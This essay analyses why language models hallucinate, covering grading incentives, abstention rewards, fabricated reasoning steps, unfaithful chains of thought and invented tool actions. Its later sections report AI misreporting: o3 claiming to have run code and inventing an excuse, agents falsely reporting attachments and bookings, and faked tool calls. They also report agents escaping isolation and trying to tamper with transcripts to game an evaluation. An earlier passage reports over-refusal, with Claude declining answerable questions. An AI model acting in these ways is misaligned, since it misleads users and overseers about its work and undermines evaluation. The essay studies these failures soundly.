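The newer o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 on PersonQA. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. It added that finding the cause would take more research.

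The figures fit this description if both rates are shares of all questions. In that case, o1 gave no definite answer to 37 of every 100 PersonQA questions, and o3 to only 8. Of the 29 additional answers from o3, 12 added to the correct total and 17 to the errors. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 75% for the answers o1 gave, as one would expect if o3 guessed on questions that o1 left unanswered. Under binary grading, o3 scores higher, with 59 points to 47, but if each error lost a point, o1 would score higher, with 31 to 26.

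The explanation doesn't fit o4-mini, which gave fewer correct answers than o1 as well as more wrong ones. OpenAI attributes o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge. These comparisons don't establish that grading changed o3's behavior, because the models differ in many ways and the system card doesn't describe the rewards used to train them.

Before OpenAI took these models out of production, it tested o3 and o4-mini again. In August 2025, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's Claude models. The models could not browse the web. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while the OpenAI models almost always attempted SimpleQA questions. On questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as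 the Claude models but also hallucinated more.

On SimpleQA, though, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so the Claude models' answers were not clearly more reliable. If a model declines the questions it would get wrong, its remaining answers should be right more often. Either the Claude models knew less than o3, or they declined many questions they could have answered. Some of their refusals were unrelated to uncertainty. For example, Sonnet 4 wouldn't name the building where a well-known YouTuber got married, saying this was private.

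OpenAI also suggested a cause other than grading, namely that it had optimized its models on the assumption that they could browse. With browsing turned on, these questions were almost trivial for current models. Some of the errors may therefore come from training the models to rely on search rather than from rewarding them for guessing. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models, did better than o3 and o4-mini on the questions about people.

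By September 2025, OpenAI had a small reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, that abstained on 52% of questions in the SimpleQA comparison described earlier, while o4-mini abstained on 1%. Its accuracy was two points lower than o4-mini's, but abstaining probably reduced its accuracy by more than that. The *Nature* article reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini gets more questions right than o4-mini when the question states how wrong answers count, so it seems to have abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly.

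### Factual recall in 2026

The *Nature* article also includes SimpleQA results for four larger reasoning models. The error and abstention rates below follow from its published scores. The last column gives accuracy when the models were told that abstaining earns nothing and that they should make their best guess.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
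| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have similar error rates because Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly and rarely abstained, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer correctly but abstained on a third of them. The researchers used default settings and warn that this isn't a controlled comparison.

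Under a rule that subtracted as many points for a wrong answer as it gave for a right one, all four models scored higher when the prompt stated the rule. GPT-5 rose from 5 points per 100 questions to 18, and Grok 4 from 2 to 22. The models were not retrained, so they could already abstain more often than they did by default. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, they still answered too often, and all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had always abstained.

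Developers have begun to report scores of this kind. The *Nature* article cites Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score", the number of correct answers minus the number of errors.

Models released in 2026 still seem to differ widely in how often they guess. Live in the Future, a website that reports results from the AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge, gives hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The 86% is probably a share of the questions GPT-5.5 didn't get right, since the model answered 57% of all questions correctly and the two figures can't both be shares of the total. That would mean about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. These figures are second-hand, so I trust the ranking more than the exact values.

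### Giving abstention its own reward

*TruthRL* comes much closer to isolating the effect of grading than comparisons between commercial models can, because it trains the same models on the same questions under two rewards. The binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The ternary reward differs only in giving 0 for an abstention. The training method rescales rewards within each group of responses, so a binary reward of +1 and −1 has the same effect as one of 1 and 0.

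Researchers trained instruction-tuned versions of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on questions from the CRAG benchmark. Neither is a specialized reasoning model. They then tested both models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. The table gives averages over the four sets when the models were given no documents.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
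| Llama, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Binary training increased errors of factual recall. Llama stopped abstaining altogether, which led to about 5 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Qwen changed in much the same way. But most of the error rate was there before binary training, since Llama already made 53 errors per 100 questions, compared with 63 afterward.

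Replacing the binary reward with the ternary one prevented many more errors than binary training had added. The share explained, as defined earlier, is 68% for Llama and 82% for Qwen. So grading abstentions like errors created a modest part of the problem in these models and left most of it in place. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' claim about why hallucinations persist.

The tradeoff was a drop in accuracy of 5.7 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen, which lost over a third of its correct answers. The relative drop was largest on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Llama's accuracy there fell from 16.4% to 8.2% and Qwen's from 13.2% to 3.6%, though errors also fell, from over 80% for both models to 16.0% for Llama and 5.3% for Qwen.

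The models abstained selectively. *TruthRL* separately examines hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. With documents to consult, Llama abstained on 84.5% of these questions after ternary training but answered nearly all of them incorrectly after binary training.

Binary training also had a different effect when the models could consult retrieved documents. It reduced Llama's average error rate from 54.1% to 47.7%, because Llama learned to find more of the answers, but Qwen's error rate still rose slightly. Training with the ternary reward lowered the rates to 18.8% for Llama and 14.6% for Qwen. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 43.5% to 19.4%, which compares the untrained Llama with the ternary-trained Llama on CRAG. After binary training, Llama's error rate on the same questions was 39.5%.

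The size of the abstention reward also matters. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG when it is given documents, for three reward sizes. Accuracy is 100% minus the error and abstention rates.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 per 100 questions and correct answers by about one. The next increase reduced errors by only 3.6 and correct answers by 6.

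Training on reference answers can also teach models to guess, as binary rewards do. *TruthRL* includes models trained only to imitate reference answers, with no scoring of their own attempts. Without documents, their error rates rose to 75.2% for Llama and 78.7% for Qwen, higher than under the binary reward. Every reference answer was definite, so the models learned to give definite answers even when they didn't have the facts. This supports a broad version of the grading-incentive account, in which any training that leaves no room for abstention encourages guessing, but it is evidence against blaming scores alone.

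Imitation can also teach a model to abstain. In a method called R-Tuning, the model attempts each training question 256 times. If it never succeeds, the reference answer becomes "I don't know". After this training, Qwen's errors fell to 11.3%, lower than with the ternary reward, but its accuracy also fell, to 9.8%.

### Asking the question another way

A model that answers a question wrongly may lack a usable record of the fact, or may have one but fail to produce it. Kim and colleagues try to tell these cases apart with what they call a re-elicitation test.

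1. Ask the question in its original wording. If the answer is right, stop.
2. If it is wrong, ask again using paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions, and different settings for how randomly the model picks its words.
3. If any reply is right, label the error a *semantic illusion*.
4. If no reply is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, label the case as uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination.
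5. If every reply is wrong and confident, label the error a *confabulation*.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question in psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that Noah built the ark. Similarly, a model may answer a question wrongly in one wording and correctly in another.

Kim and colleagues ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They used up to 30 paraphrases, though about ten were enough to produce fairly stable labels. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the models' initial wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% confabulations and 2% cases of uncertainty.

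The 62% may include errors where the model didn't know the answer. A single correct reply is enough to label an error a semantic illusion, and that reply may have been a lucky guess. The median semantic illusion was answered correctly on only 17% of paraphrases for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each of ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't give the answer away, but that does not rule out luck. The labels settle down after about ten paraphrases, which is some evidence against luck as the main explanation, since lucky guesses would keep turning confabulations into semantic illusions with more attempts.

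They then used the labels to evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods were given only the original questions. Methods that change how the model generates its answer, or that check the answer afterwards, corrected almost no confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20%, but even these corrected a larger share of semantic illusions. The table gives averages for the seven detection methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. Correction rates are shares of the errors a method had flagged.

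| Result | Semantic illusions | Confabulations |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only instructions | 35.6% | 34.2% |
| Missed, "I don't know" also allowed | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Corrected, answer-only instructions | 29.5% | 3.9% |
| Corrected, "I don't know" also allowed | 30.4% | 2.2% |

The rates of missed errors varied so much between methods that small differences in the first two rows mean little. The gap in correction is much clearer, but it partly follows from the definitions. A semantic illusion is an error that another attempt can fix, and many of these methods in effect give the model another attempt. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that don't rephrase anything, including those that supply outside knowledge. That reply is fairly convincing for outside knowledge, which could have corrected confabulations just as well if it had contained the missing facts.

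The detectors also gave their highest hallucination scores to responses in the uncertainty category. A detector that mainly picks up uncertainty the model can already express is little help in catching confident errors.

### Which errors a change of grading could reach

Changing how a model is graded can't give it a fact it doesn't have, so at best it can replace a confabulation with an abstention. This looks feasible for most confabulations. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of the initial errors to 4%, and the uncertainty category grew from 2% to 32%. One uncertain reply among many is enough to change the label, so the models may still have answered confidently most of the time. But they could express uncertainty about most of these questions without further training.

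The ternary reward can build on this. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly six times and abstains twice. Under the binary reward, all eight responses score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the ternary reward, the abstentions score higher than the errors and become more likely. The remaining 4% are harder to change, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a response that the model sometimes gives. If all eight responses are wrong answers, they score the same under either reward, and the model would have to learn to abstain by training on other questions.

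Training can teach a model either to answer semantic illusions correctly or to abstain on them. If only one of the eight attempts is right and most of the others are wrong, the ternary reward strengthens both the right answer and the abstentions. The binary reward strengthens only the right answer, which may partly explain why it produced the highest accuracy in *TruthRL*. If each error subtracts a point, a model that is right only 15% of the time would still score higher by abstaining, but it would lose the occasional correct answer.

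Kim and colleagues label an error a semantic illusion if the model answers at least one version of the question correctly, however often it says "I don't know" to the others. Adding permission to abstain can therefore never take a question out of that category. The share of semantic illusions barely changed with that permission, from 62% to 64%, but because of the labeling rule, this doesn't show that permission has no effect on them.

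*TruthRL* doesn't sort its errors into these types, so how much of the fall came from each is unknown. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so running the re-elicitation test on the versions trained with binary and ternary rewards would measure this directly. The result would cover only the facts in final answers. A reward that ignores the chain of thought doesn't penalize a false fact stated there.

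## Fabricated reasoning steps

A solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step still earns the full outcome reward. Researchers describe several kinds of bad step as hallucinated or unfaithful, and training affects them in different ways.

### Three kinds of bad step

A *false fact* can appear partway through a chain of thought. A model asked how old the Eiffel Tower was in 1900 might write "the tower opened in 1887" and then subtract correctly.

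An *invalid inference* is a step that doesn't follow from what came before, such as 17 × 4 = 58 in the teacher's ticket calculation. In a proof, it can be an invented lemma, a supporting result that the model presents as established although it is false or unproven.

An *unfaithful explanation* is a step that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose the answer to a multiplication problem is 408, and a model has trained on so many similar problems that it would give that answer without any working. If it writes out the multiplication first, the explanation is unfaithful even if every line is correct, because the working didn't produce the answer.

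Whether these count as hallucinations depends on the definition.

| Definition of hallucination | False fact | Invalid inference | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false statement anywhere in the output | Yes | If its result is false | Not if every step is true |
| Confident wrong final answer | Only if the answer is wrong too | Only if the answer is wrong too | Only if the answer is wrong too |
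| Statement that a given document doesn't support | If the document doesn't support it | If the document doesn't support it | Not if the document supports every step |
| Contradiction within one response | Only if another step contradicts it | Often | Only if the chain and the answer disagree |

False facts and invalid inferences are fabricated steps. An unfaithful explanation made up of true steps is a different problem, because it misleads a reader about the model and not about the tickets. (If the model claims to have run a computation that it never ran, that is an invented action.)

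The word "unfaithful" adds to the confusion because papers use it differently. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng et al., 2026) calls a step unfaithful if it contradicts the passage supplied with the question or isn't supported by it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) uses "faithfulness" for whether a chain reflects how the model reached its answer. A chain can be faithful in either sense without being faithful in the other.

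### How a right answer rewards a wrong step

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the common training method, described earlier, that compares each response with its group's average. A solution's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive advantage makes a solution more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic version, every token in a solution gets the same advantage.

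Suppose a model writes eight responses to a maths problem. One is correct and sound, another reaches the correct answer using an invented lemma, five are wrong, and one is just "I don't know". If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Both responses with correct answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, so training reinforces the invented lemma as strongly as the valid steps.

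The table compares this with two other ways of grading the same eight solutions. The middle column gives 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, as the ternary reward in *TruthRL* does. In the last column, a checker reads the steps and gives 0 to the solution with the invented lemma.

| Solution | Binary reward | Abstention credited | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and sound | 1.73 | 1.60 | 2.65 |
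| Correct through an invented lemma | 1.73 | 1.60 | −0.38 |
| Wrong (each of five) | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.38 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | 0.44 | −0.38 |

Crediting abstention changes the fate of "I don't know" but still treats the two correct solutions alike. Only checking the steps separates them.

Wrong steps are common enough to matter even in solutions that reach the right answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) judges each step separately in 1,000 maths solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with the right answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong but would have earned the same reward as the correct steps. The mismatch was larger in solutions with a wrong answer, where 49.9% of the steps were correct but would have received the same penalty as the mistakes.

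In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count whole solutions instead of steps. They call a solution a *flawed positive* if its answer is right but at least one step is logically invalid. A Qwen3-32B judge classified 20% to 40% of the solutions with correct answers as flawed positives in three models that had not yet received the paper's training. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose but the flawed share stayed at about 30%.

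The GRPO example predicts a roughly steady share. If sound and flawed solutions get the same advantage, the reward doesn't directly change the balance between them. So outcome training seems to have preserved the flawed share in this model. But since the model got more answers right, it also wrote more flawed solutions that earned full credit.

### Is an invented lemma a guess?

Defenders of the grading-incentive account could reply that an invented lemma is a guess. A model that can't prove a step can stop and score 0, or make up the step and perhaps score 1. On this view, false answers and false steps both result from grading only the final answer.

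The reply is partly right. Ding and colleagues include answer-guessing among the flaws they look for, and a model that guesses a number and writes some steps around it is doing what Kalai and colleagues describe. Credit for abstaining could also indirectly discourage some invented lemmas. If a correct answer earns a point and an error loses one, a bluff that leads to a wrong answer three times out of four scores −0.5 on average, while abstaining scores 0. But a bluff that usually leads to the right answer would still score higher than abstaining.

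The reply also leaves out a third option. A model could write "I haven't proved this lemma, but if it holds, the answer is 12". As with a hedged date, if the answer key accepts 12, this response gets the same score of 1 as a response that presents the lemma as proved, so binary grading doesn't reward the model for hiding the gap in its argument.

Grading only the final answer can therefore cause both guessing and fabricated steps, but the two problems need different remedies. Giving credit for abstaining affects whether a model answers. An invented lemma that leads to the right answer will go unnoticed unless someone checks the reasoning.

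### Facts the model knows but misstates

Some false facts in a chain aren't gaps in the model's knowledge. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, from July 2026, calls an error a *context-sensitive factual hallucination* if the model misstates a fact while reasoning but gets it right when asked separately. The study looked for such errors in two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using 2,500 problems and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as the judge:

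1. The small model solves a problem, and the judge checks the final answer. If it is right, the chain goes no further.
2. If the answer is wrong, the judge finds the hallucinated step and labels it either a conflict with the context or a factual error.
3. If it is a factual error, the judge turns the fact into a standalone question for the small model.
4. A wrong reply means a knowledge gap. A right reply means a context-sensitive error.

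Context-sensitive errors made up nearly 70% of the hallucinated samples. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, they occurred in 22.76% of all problems, while knowledge gaps occurred in 3.80% and context conflicts in 7.12%. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the same chains, context-sensitive errors were still the largest group, but their share of the errors fell from 68% to 59%.

The procedure doesn't establish that the surrounding text caused these errors because, as with the re-elicitation test, the difference between two attempts may be chance. Regenerating the same step several times in its original context would distinguish interference from chance. The researchers did add irrelevant conditions to other maths problems, and they report that the results support their explanation.

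The study also covers only chains with wrong answers, so it can't count the false steps that an outcome reward reinforces when a chain reaches the right answer. The reward already penalizes the chains that the study covers.

If the label is right, though, abstention is a poor remedy for these errors, because the model could have stated the fact correctly.

### What graders found in proofs

Invalid inferences are easier to study in written proofs, because a proof has no final number that could be correct despite bad reasoning. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and each model tried each problem four times. Four experts, all former members of national Olympiad teams or finalists in team selection, graded the proofs, with two marking each problem.

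The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven models scored 2.0 or less. These models had done well in competitions graded only on numerical answers. The scores describe early reasoning models and are not a guide to current ones. Even within the study, the updated R1 scored far higher than the original's 2.0, although it was released after the problems were public.

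The experts recorded the first serious mistake in each failed proof. The most common kind was flawed logic, including unjustified leaps and crucial steps that the model dismissed as trivial. Arithmetic and algebra were mostly sound. In many proofs, the model checked a pattern in a few small cases and then asserted that it always held, which often gives the right number but doesn't prove the pattern.

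Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems and papers that the graders couldn't find, especially on problems it failed to solve. All four of its attempts at the sixth problem contained such citations. Citing a made-up theorem is both a factual error, because the source doesn't exist, and a reasoning error, because the proof depends on it. Petrov and colleagues suspect that the model learned to rely on internet access and produces plausible citations without it, but they didn't test this.

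The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, though o3 conceded in two attempts that it couldn't produce a rigorous proof. Human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded. The models' false claims look like the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, and the competition's marking encourages guessing, since a failed proof can earn partial credit and never loses points. But the study compares finished models, so it can't show whether the rewards used in training caused the false claims.

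Many of the models boxed a final answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. This looks like a direct effect of outcome rewards, because training programs often locate the final answer by the box around it. On the fifth problem, QwQ correctly worked out that the solution was all even numbers, but then concluded that the answer had to be a single integer and boxed 2.

### Explanations that don't explain

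In 2025 Anthropic traced the internal computation of one of its models and found a case where the model worked backwards from a hinted answer to steps that would lead to it. Steps written this way may be true or false, and a reader can't tell from the steps alone whether the model started with the answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues use a test that doesn't require tracing. They cut a chain off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability of the answer it would have given after the full chain. If pₖ is this probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, their measure of causal importance is

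CIR = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the model is already 90% likely to give its answer before it writes any reasoning, and remains so throughout, CIR is 0. A high value means that the answer becomes likely only late in the chain.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much the reasoning chain influenced the answer (CIR). CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18, where the model had in effect settled on an answer before it began to reason. On puzzles where the chain had little influence and another model could get little from it, training without a chain improved accuracy about as much as training with one. The chain's influence and its usefulness to another model both rose reliably only on puzzles where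 accuracy improved by more than 50 points, presumably because those puzzles had to be worked through step by step.

These results show that an outcome reward can raise accuracy while the written reasoning becomes less relevant to the answer, but they don't show that the reasoning became false. A person who knows a multiplication by heart can still write out a correct derivation, which would have a CIR of 0. The study tested small models on puzzles that many of them could solve without reasoning, so harder problems may give different results.

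A reader can catch a related fault by comparing the reasoning chain with the final answer. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes *think-answer mismatch*, in which the two don't match. Another example is a confident answer that follows a chain containing doubts.

The grading-incentive account is of little help with unfaithful explanations. The model gives the same answer with the same confidence whether or not the chain produced it, so it isn't choosing between guessing and abstaining. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found two remedies. One was a small amount of training on good worked examples before reinforcement learning. The other was an extra reward for chains that influence the answer and are clear enough for another model to follow. Adding this reward gave the same accuracy as using the outcome reward alone.

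### Rewarding the steps directly

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, were among the first to reward individual steps to reduce hallucination in reasoning models. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. They chose only questions where R1 did worse, so the sample doesn't show whether reasoning lowers accuracy overall.

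They also argue mathematically that binary rewards make training unstable when right answers are rare. They show that the variance of the training signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. They describe this variance as extremely high when p is small, but it is close to 0. The ratio of the variance to the square of the average signal does become large. It is (1 − p)/p, or 99 when p is 1%. Such noise could slow learning, but the argument doesn't explain why it would produce false statements in particular.

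The FSPO method compares each sentence in the chain with Wikipedia text supplied for the question. A sentence scores 1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither, as with remarks such as "Wait". If a solution has a positive advantage, FSPO reverses its sign for sentences that the text contradicts. It also reverses a negative advantage for sentences that the text supports, so training still encourages true statements in a failed solution.

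FSPO can catch false facts, but it wouldn't catch the invented lemma, because the Wikipedia extracts it checks against can't show whether an inference is valid. Li and Ng also trained on maths problems, but for those they rewarded only the final answer.

After training with FSPO, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on a test of telling true answers from hallucinated ones. Part of that gain could come from reinforcement learning of any kind. Li and Ng compared FSPO directly with GRPO and report that reasoning chains of similar length contained more supported statements under FSPO.

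*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* includes an independent rerun of FSPO and GRPO on three models, with mixed results. The table shows FSPO's score minus GRPO's, in percentage points.

| Model | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +3.2 | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +3.6 | −5.4 | +0.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | −0.9 | +0.9 | +1.4 |

FSPO did better on HotpotQA with all three models, but the training questions also came from HotpotQA. The researchers were promoting a rival method, though they say they trained every method under identical settings. All three tests score only the final answers, so the rerun doesn't measure whether the chains improved.

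Their own method, SSC-GRPO, needs no outside text. It prompts the model being trained to judge whether each step agrees with the other solutions in its group, and gives more weight to solutions with right answers. Steps that agree get a larger share of the advantage, but the adjustment can change a step's advantage by at most 20%. In the example above, the invented lemma's advantage of 1.73 could fall no lower than 1.38, so training would still reinforce it.

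After this training, context-sensitive errors fell from 22.76% of all problems to 16.90%, while correct answers rose from 66.32% to 72.24%. The baseline for these figures is the model before any of this training, not plain GRPO. The study looks for these errors only in solutions with wrong answers, so any training that raised accuracy could have produced much of the fall. On the three hallucination tests, the same model scored 0.9 to 1.7 points higher than plain GRPO.

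Nie and colleagues tested chains more directly, using questions about a supplied passage. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the passage supported 67% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before further training, but only 6% of the model's chains were free of unsupported sentences. Long chains are likely to fail this measure even if few of their sentences lack support. A chain of 50 sentences, each with a 5% chance of lacking support, would pass only 8% of the time. In chains with right answers, 21% of sentences lacked support, compared with 41% in chains with wrong answers.

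Training this model with plain GRPO made its answers more faithful to the passage but its reasoning chains less faithful. This is the clearest sign that an outcome reward can increase fabricated steps, though it comes from a single curve for one small model on one dataset. The improvement in answers also didn't carry over to the other models. The table shows the share of answers that the passage supported, averaged over five datasets. FaithRL is the step-level method that Nie and colleagues propose.

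| Model | Before training | Plain GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

When the answer is right, FaithRL gives each supported sentence in the chain a reward of 1 and each unsupported one −1. When a checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model also goes back to the point just before it and writes a new continuation, so training can directly compare the bad step with its replacement. In the DeepSeek model, unsupported sentences fell from 21% to 8% in chains with right answers and from 41% to 14% in chains with wrong ones.

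Much of the improvement seems to come from the rewriting. Without it, the DeepSeek model's share of supported answers was 67.2%, hardly better than before training and well below plain GRPO. So scoring each sentence may not be enough unless the model is also given a better way to continue.

Step rewards also create new ways to earn credit without reasoning well. Nie and colleagues had to penalize repetition because the model padded its chains with true but useless sentences. Ding and colleagues tried rewarding the proportion of correct steps before the first error, and the model learned to write only the steps it was most confident in. This is a bad kind of abstention because it leaves unmarked gaps in the argument.

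Ding and colleagues prefer a simpler method, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning (a "flawed positive"), and −1 for a wrong answer. If two of eight solutions are correct and one of those is flawed, the flawed one still gets a positive advantage of 0.90 because most of the group scored lower. If six are correct and one of those is flawed, its advantage is −0.44. The method therefore tolerates flawed solutions while the model gets most answers wrong and discourages them once it gets most right. Ding and colleagues report fewer flawed positives and higher scores on competition maths.

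The balance between rewarding steps and rewarding answers also affects whether the reasoning is valid. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares reward schemes for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model scored 0.40 on the paper's measure of valid reasoning when it was rewarded only for its answers, and 0.60 when 90% of the reward came from the steps. When trained only on step rewards, it often produced steps that were plausible on their own but contradicted each other.

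All these methods depend on a checker that can recognize a bad step, but checkers can be too lenient or too strict. When Petrov and colleagues had language models regrade the Olympiad proofs, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the human graders gave them 0.9. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too strict and flag trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), checking every claim in the chain gave inconsistent results, perhaps because the checker treated tentative ideas as final claims even when the model later corrected them. The researchers got a better balance by checking a summary of the chain.

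Rewarding a model for abstaining hasn't, by itself, been shown to reduce fabricated steps. Nie and colleagues list *TruthRL* among the methods that focus on the answer and largely overlook the reasoning chain, and they don't test a model trained with an abstention reward. Any test would have to count bad steps separately in the solutions the model still completes. A model that abstains more often writes fewer full solutions, so its total number of bad steps could fall even if its reasoning were no better.

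## Invented actions and tool results

A reader can't check a model's claim "I opened the price list" just by reading it, as they could a proof, because the sentence is the same whether or not the model opened anything.

### What a log can settle

Tool use can go wrong in different places, and papers on hallucination don't always keep the failures apart.

| Failure | Example from the teacher's exchange | What the log contains |
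|---|---|---|
| False report of a past action | "I opened the price list" | No request to open the file |
| Call to a tool that doesn't exist | A request to a "ticket checker" that nobody installed | The request and an error message |
| Made-up tool output | "The file gives the price as 24 euros" | No result with that content |

Calling a missing tool does little harm if the software returns an error and the model reports it. But a model that carries on as though the call had worked has invented an action, and usually an output too.

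General knowledge does not help catch these failures. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to email a new employee and attach the staff handbook. The agent wrote that the handbook was attached, but its request to the email tool contained no attachment. Another agent, booking flights, described web pages without taking the snapshots it needed to see them. It created two real calendar entries with the status "confirmed" and then falsely told the user that the booking was complete.

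*MCAIR* (2026) turns this kind of check into a definition for whole tasks. An agent's final report is unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task, but the recorded steps don't support that conclusion. The definition leaves out agents that finish a task without claiming to, since they don't mislead anyone into relying on missing work.

A log is only good evidence if the model can't write to it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. Some expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with those transcripts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96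 of about 1,300 transcripts.

### Transluce's tests of o3

Much of the discussion of invented actions goes back to April 2025, when the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. They tested o3 shortly before OpenAI released it, without giving it a tool for running code. When a user asked for a random prime number, o3 gave a long number and claimed to have generated and tested it with Python code. The user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, and o3 said it had copied the number incorrectly.

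Checking the response against an answer key could reveal only the wrong number. The claim about Python and the excuse about copying are both invented actions, and the excuse would have been false even if the number had been prime.

To find more cases, Chowdhury and colleagues used investigator agents, language models that play the user and steer a conversation toward the behavior under study. A language-model grader then searched the transcripts for claims of actions the tested model couldn't have taken. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have used a laptop outside the chat. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than its GPT-series models.

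Chowdhury and colleagues warn against generalizing from their rates. The investigators were trying to provoke false claims, so the rates don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Comparing the o-series and GPT-series models is more informative, because both faced the same kind of investigator. But the two families differ in more than whether they reason before answering, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

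### Why a model might report work it didn't do

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest several causes, which could all act together. Only some are grading incentives in the strict sense used earlier, where the grader scores the false statement itself, a guess can earn credit, and abstaining earns none.

| Hypothesis | How it could produce a false claim | Strictly a grading incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | Outcome rewards pay for lucky answers, so the model answers even when it can't work the answer out | For the answer, but not for the claim about how the model got it |
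| Imagined tool use | Writing out a pretend run of some code helps the model reach right answers, so training reinforces the pretense | No |
| Missing tools | The model trained with tools and still writes as if it had them when a tester switches them off | No |
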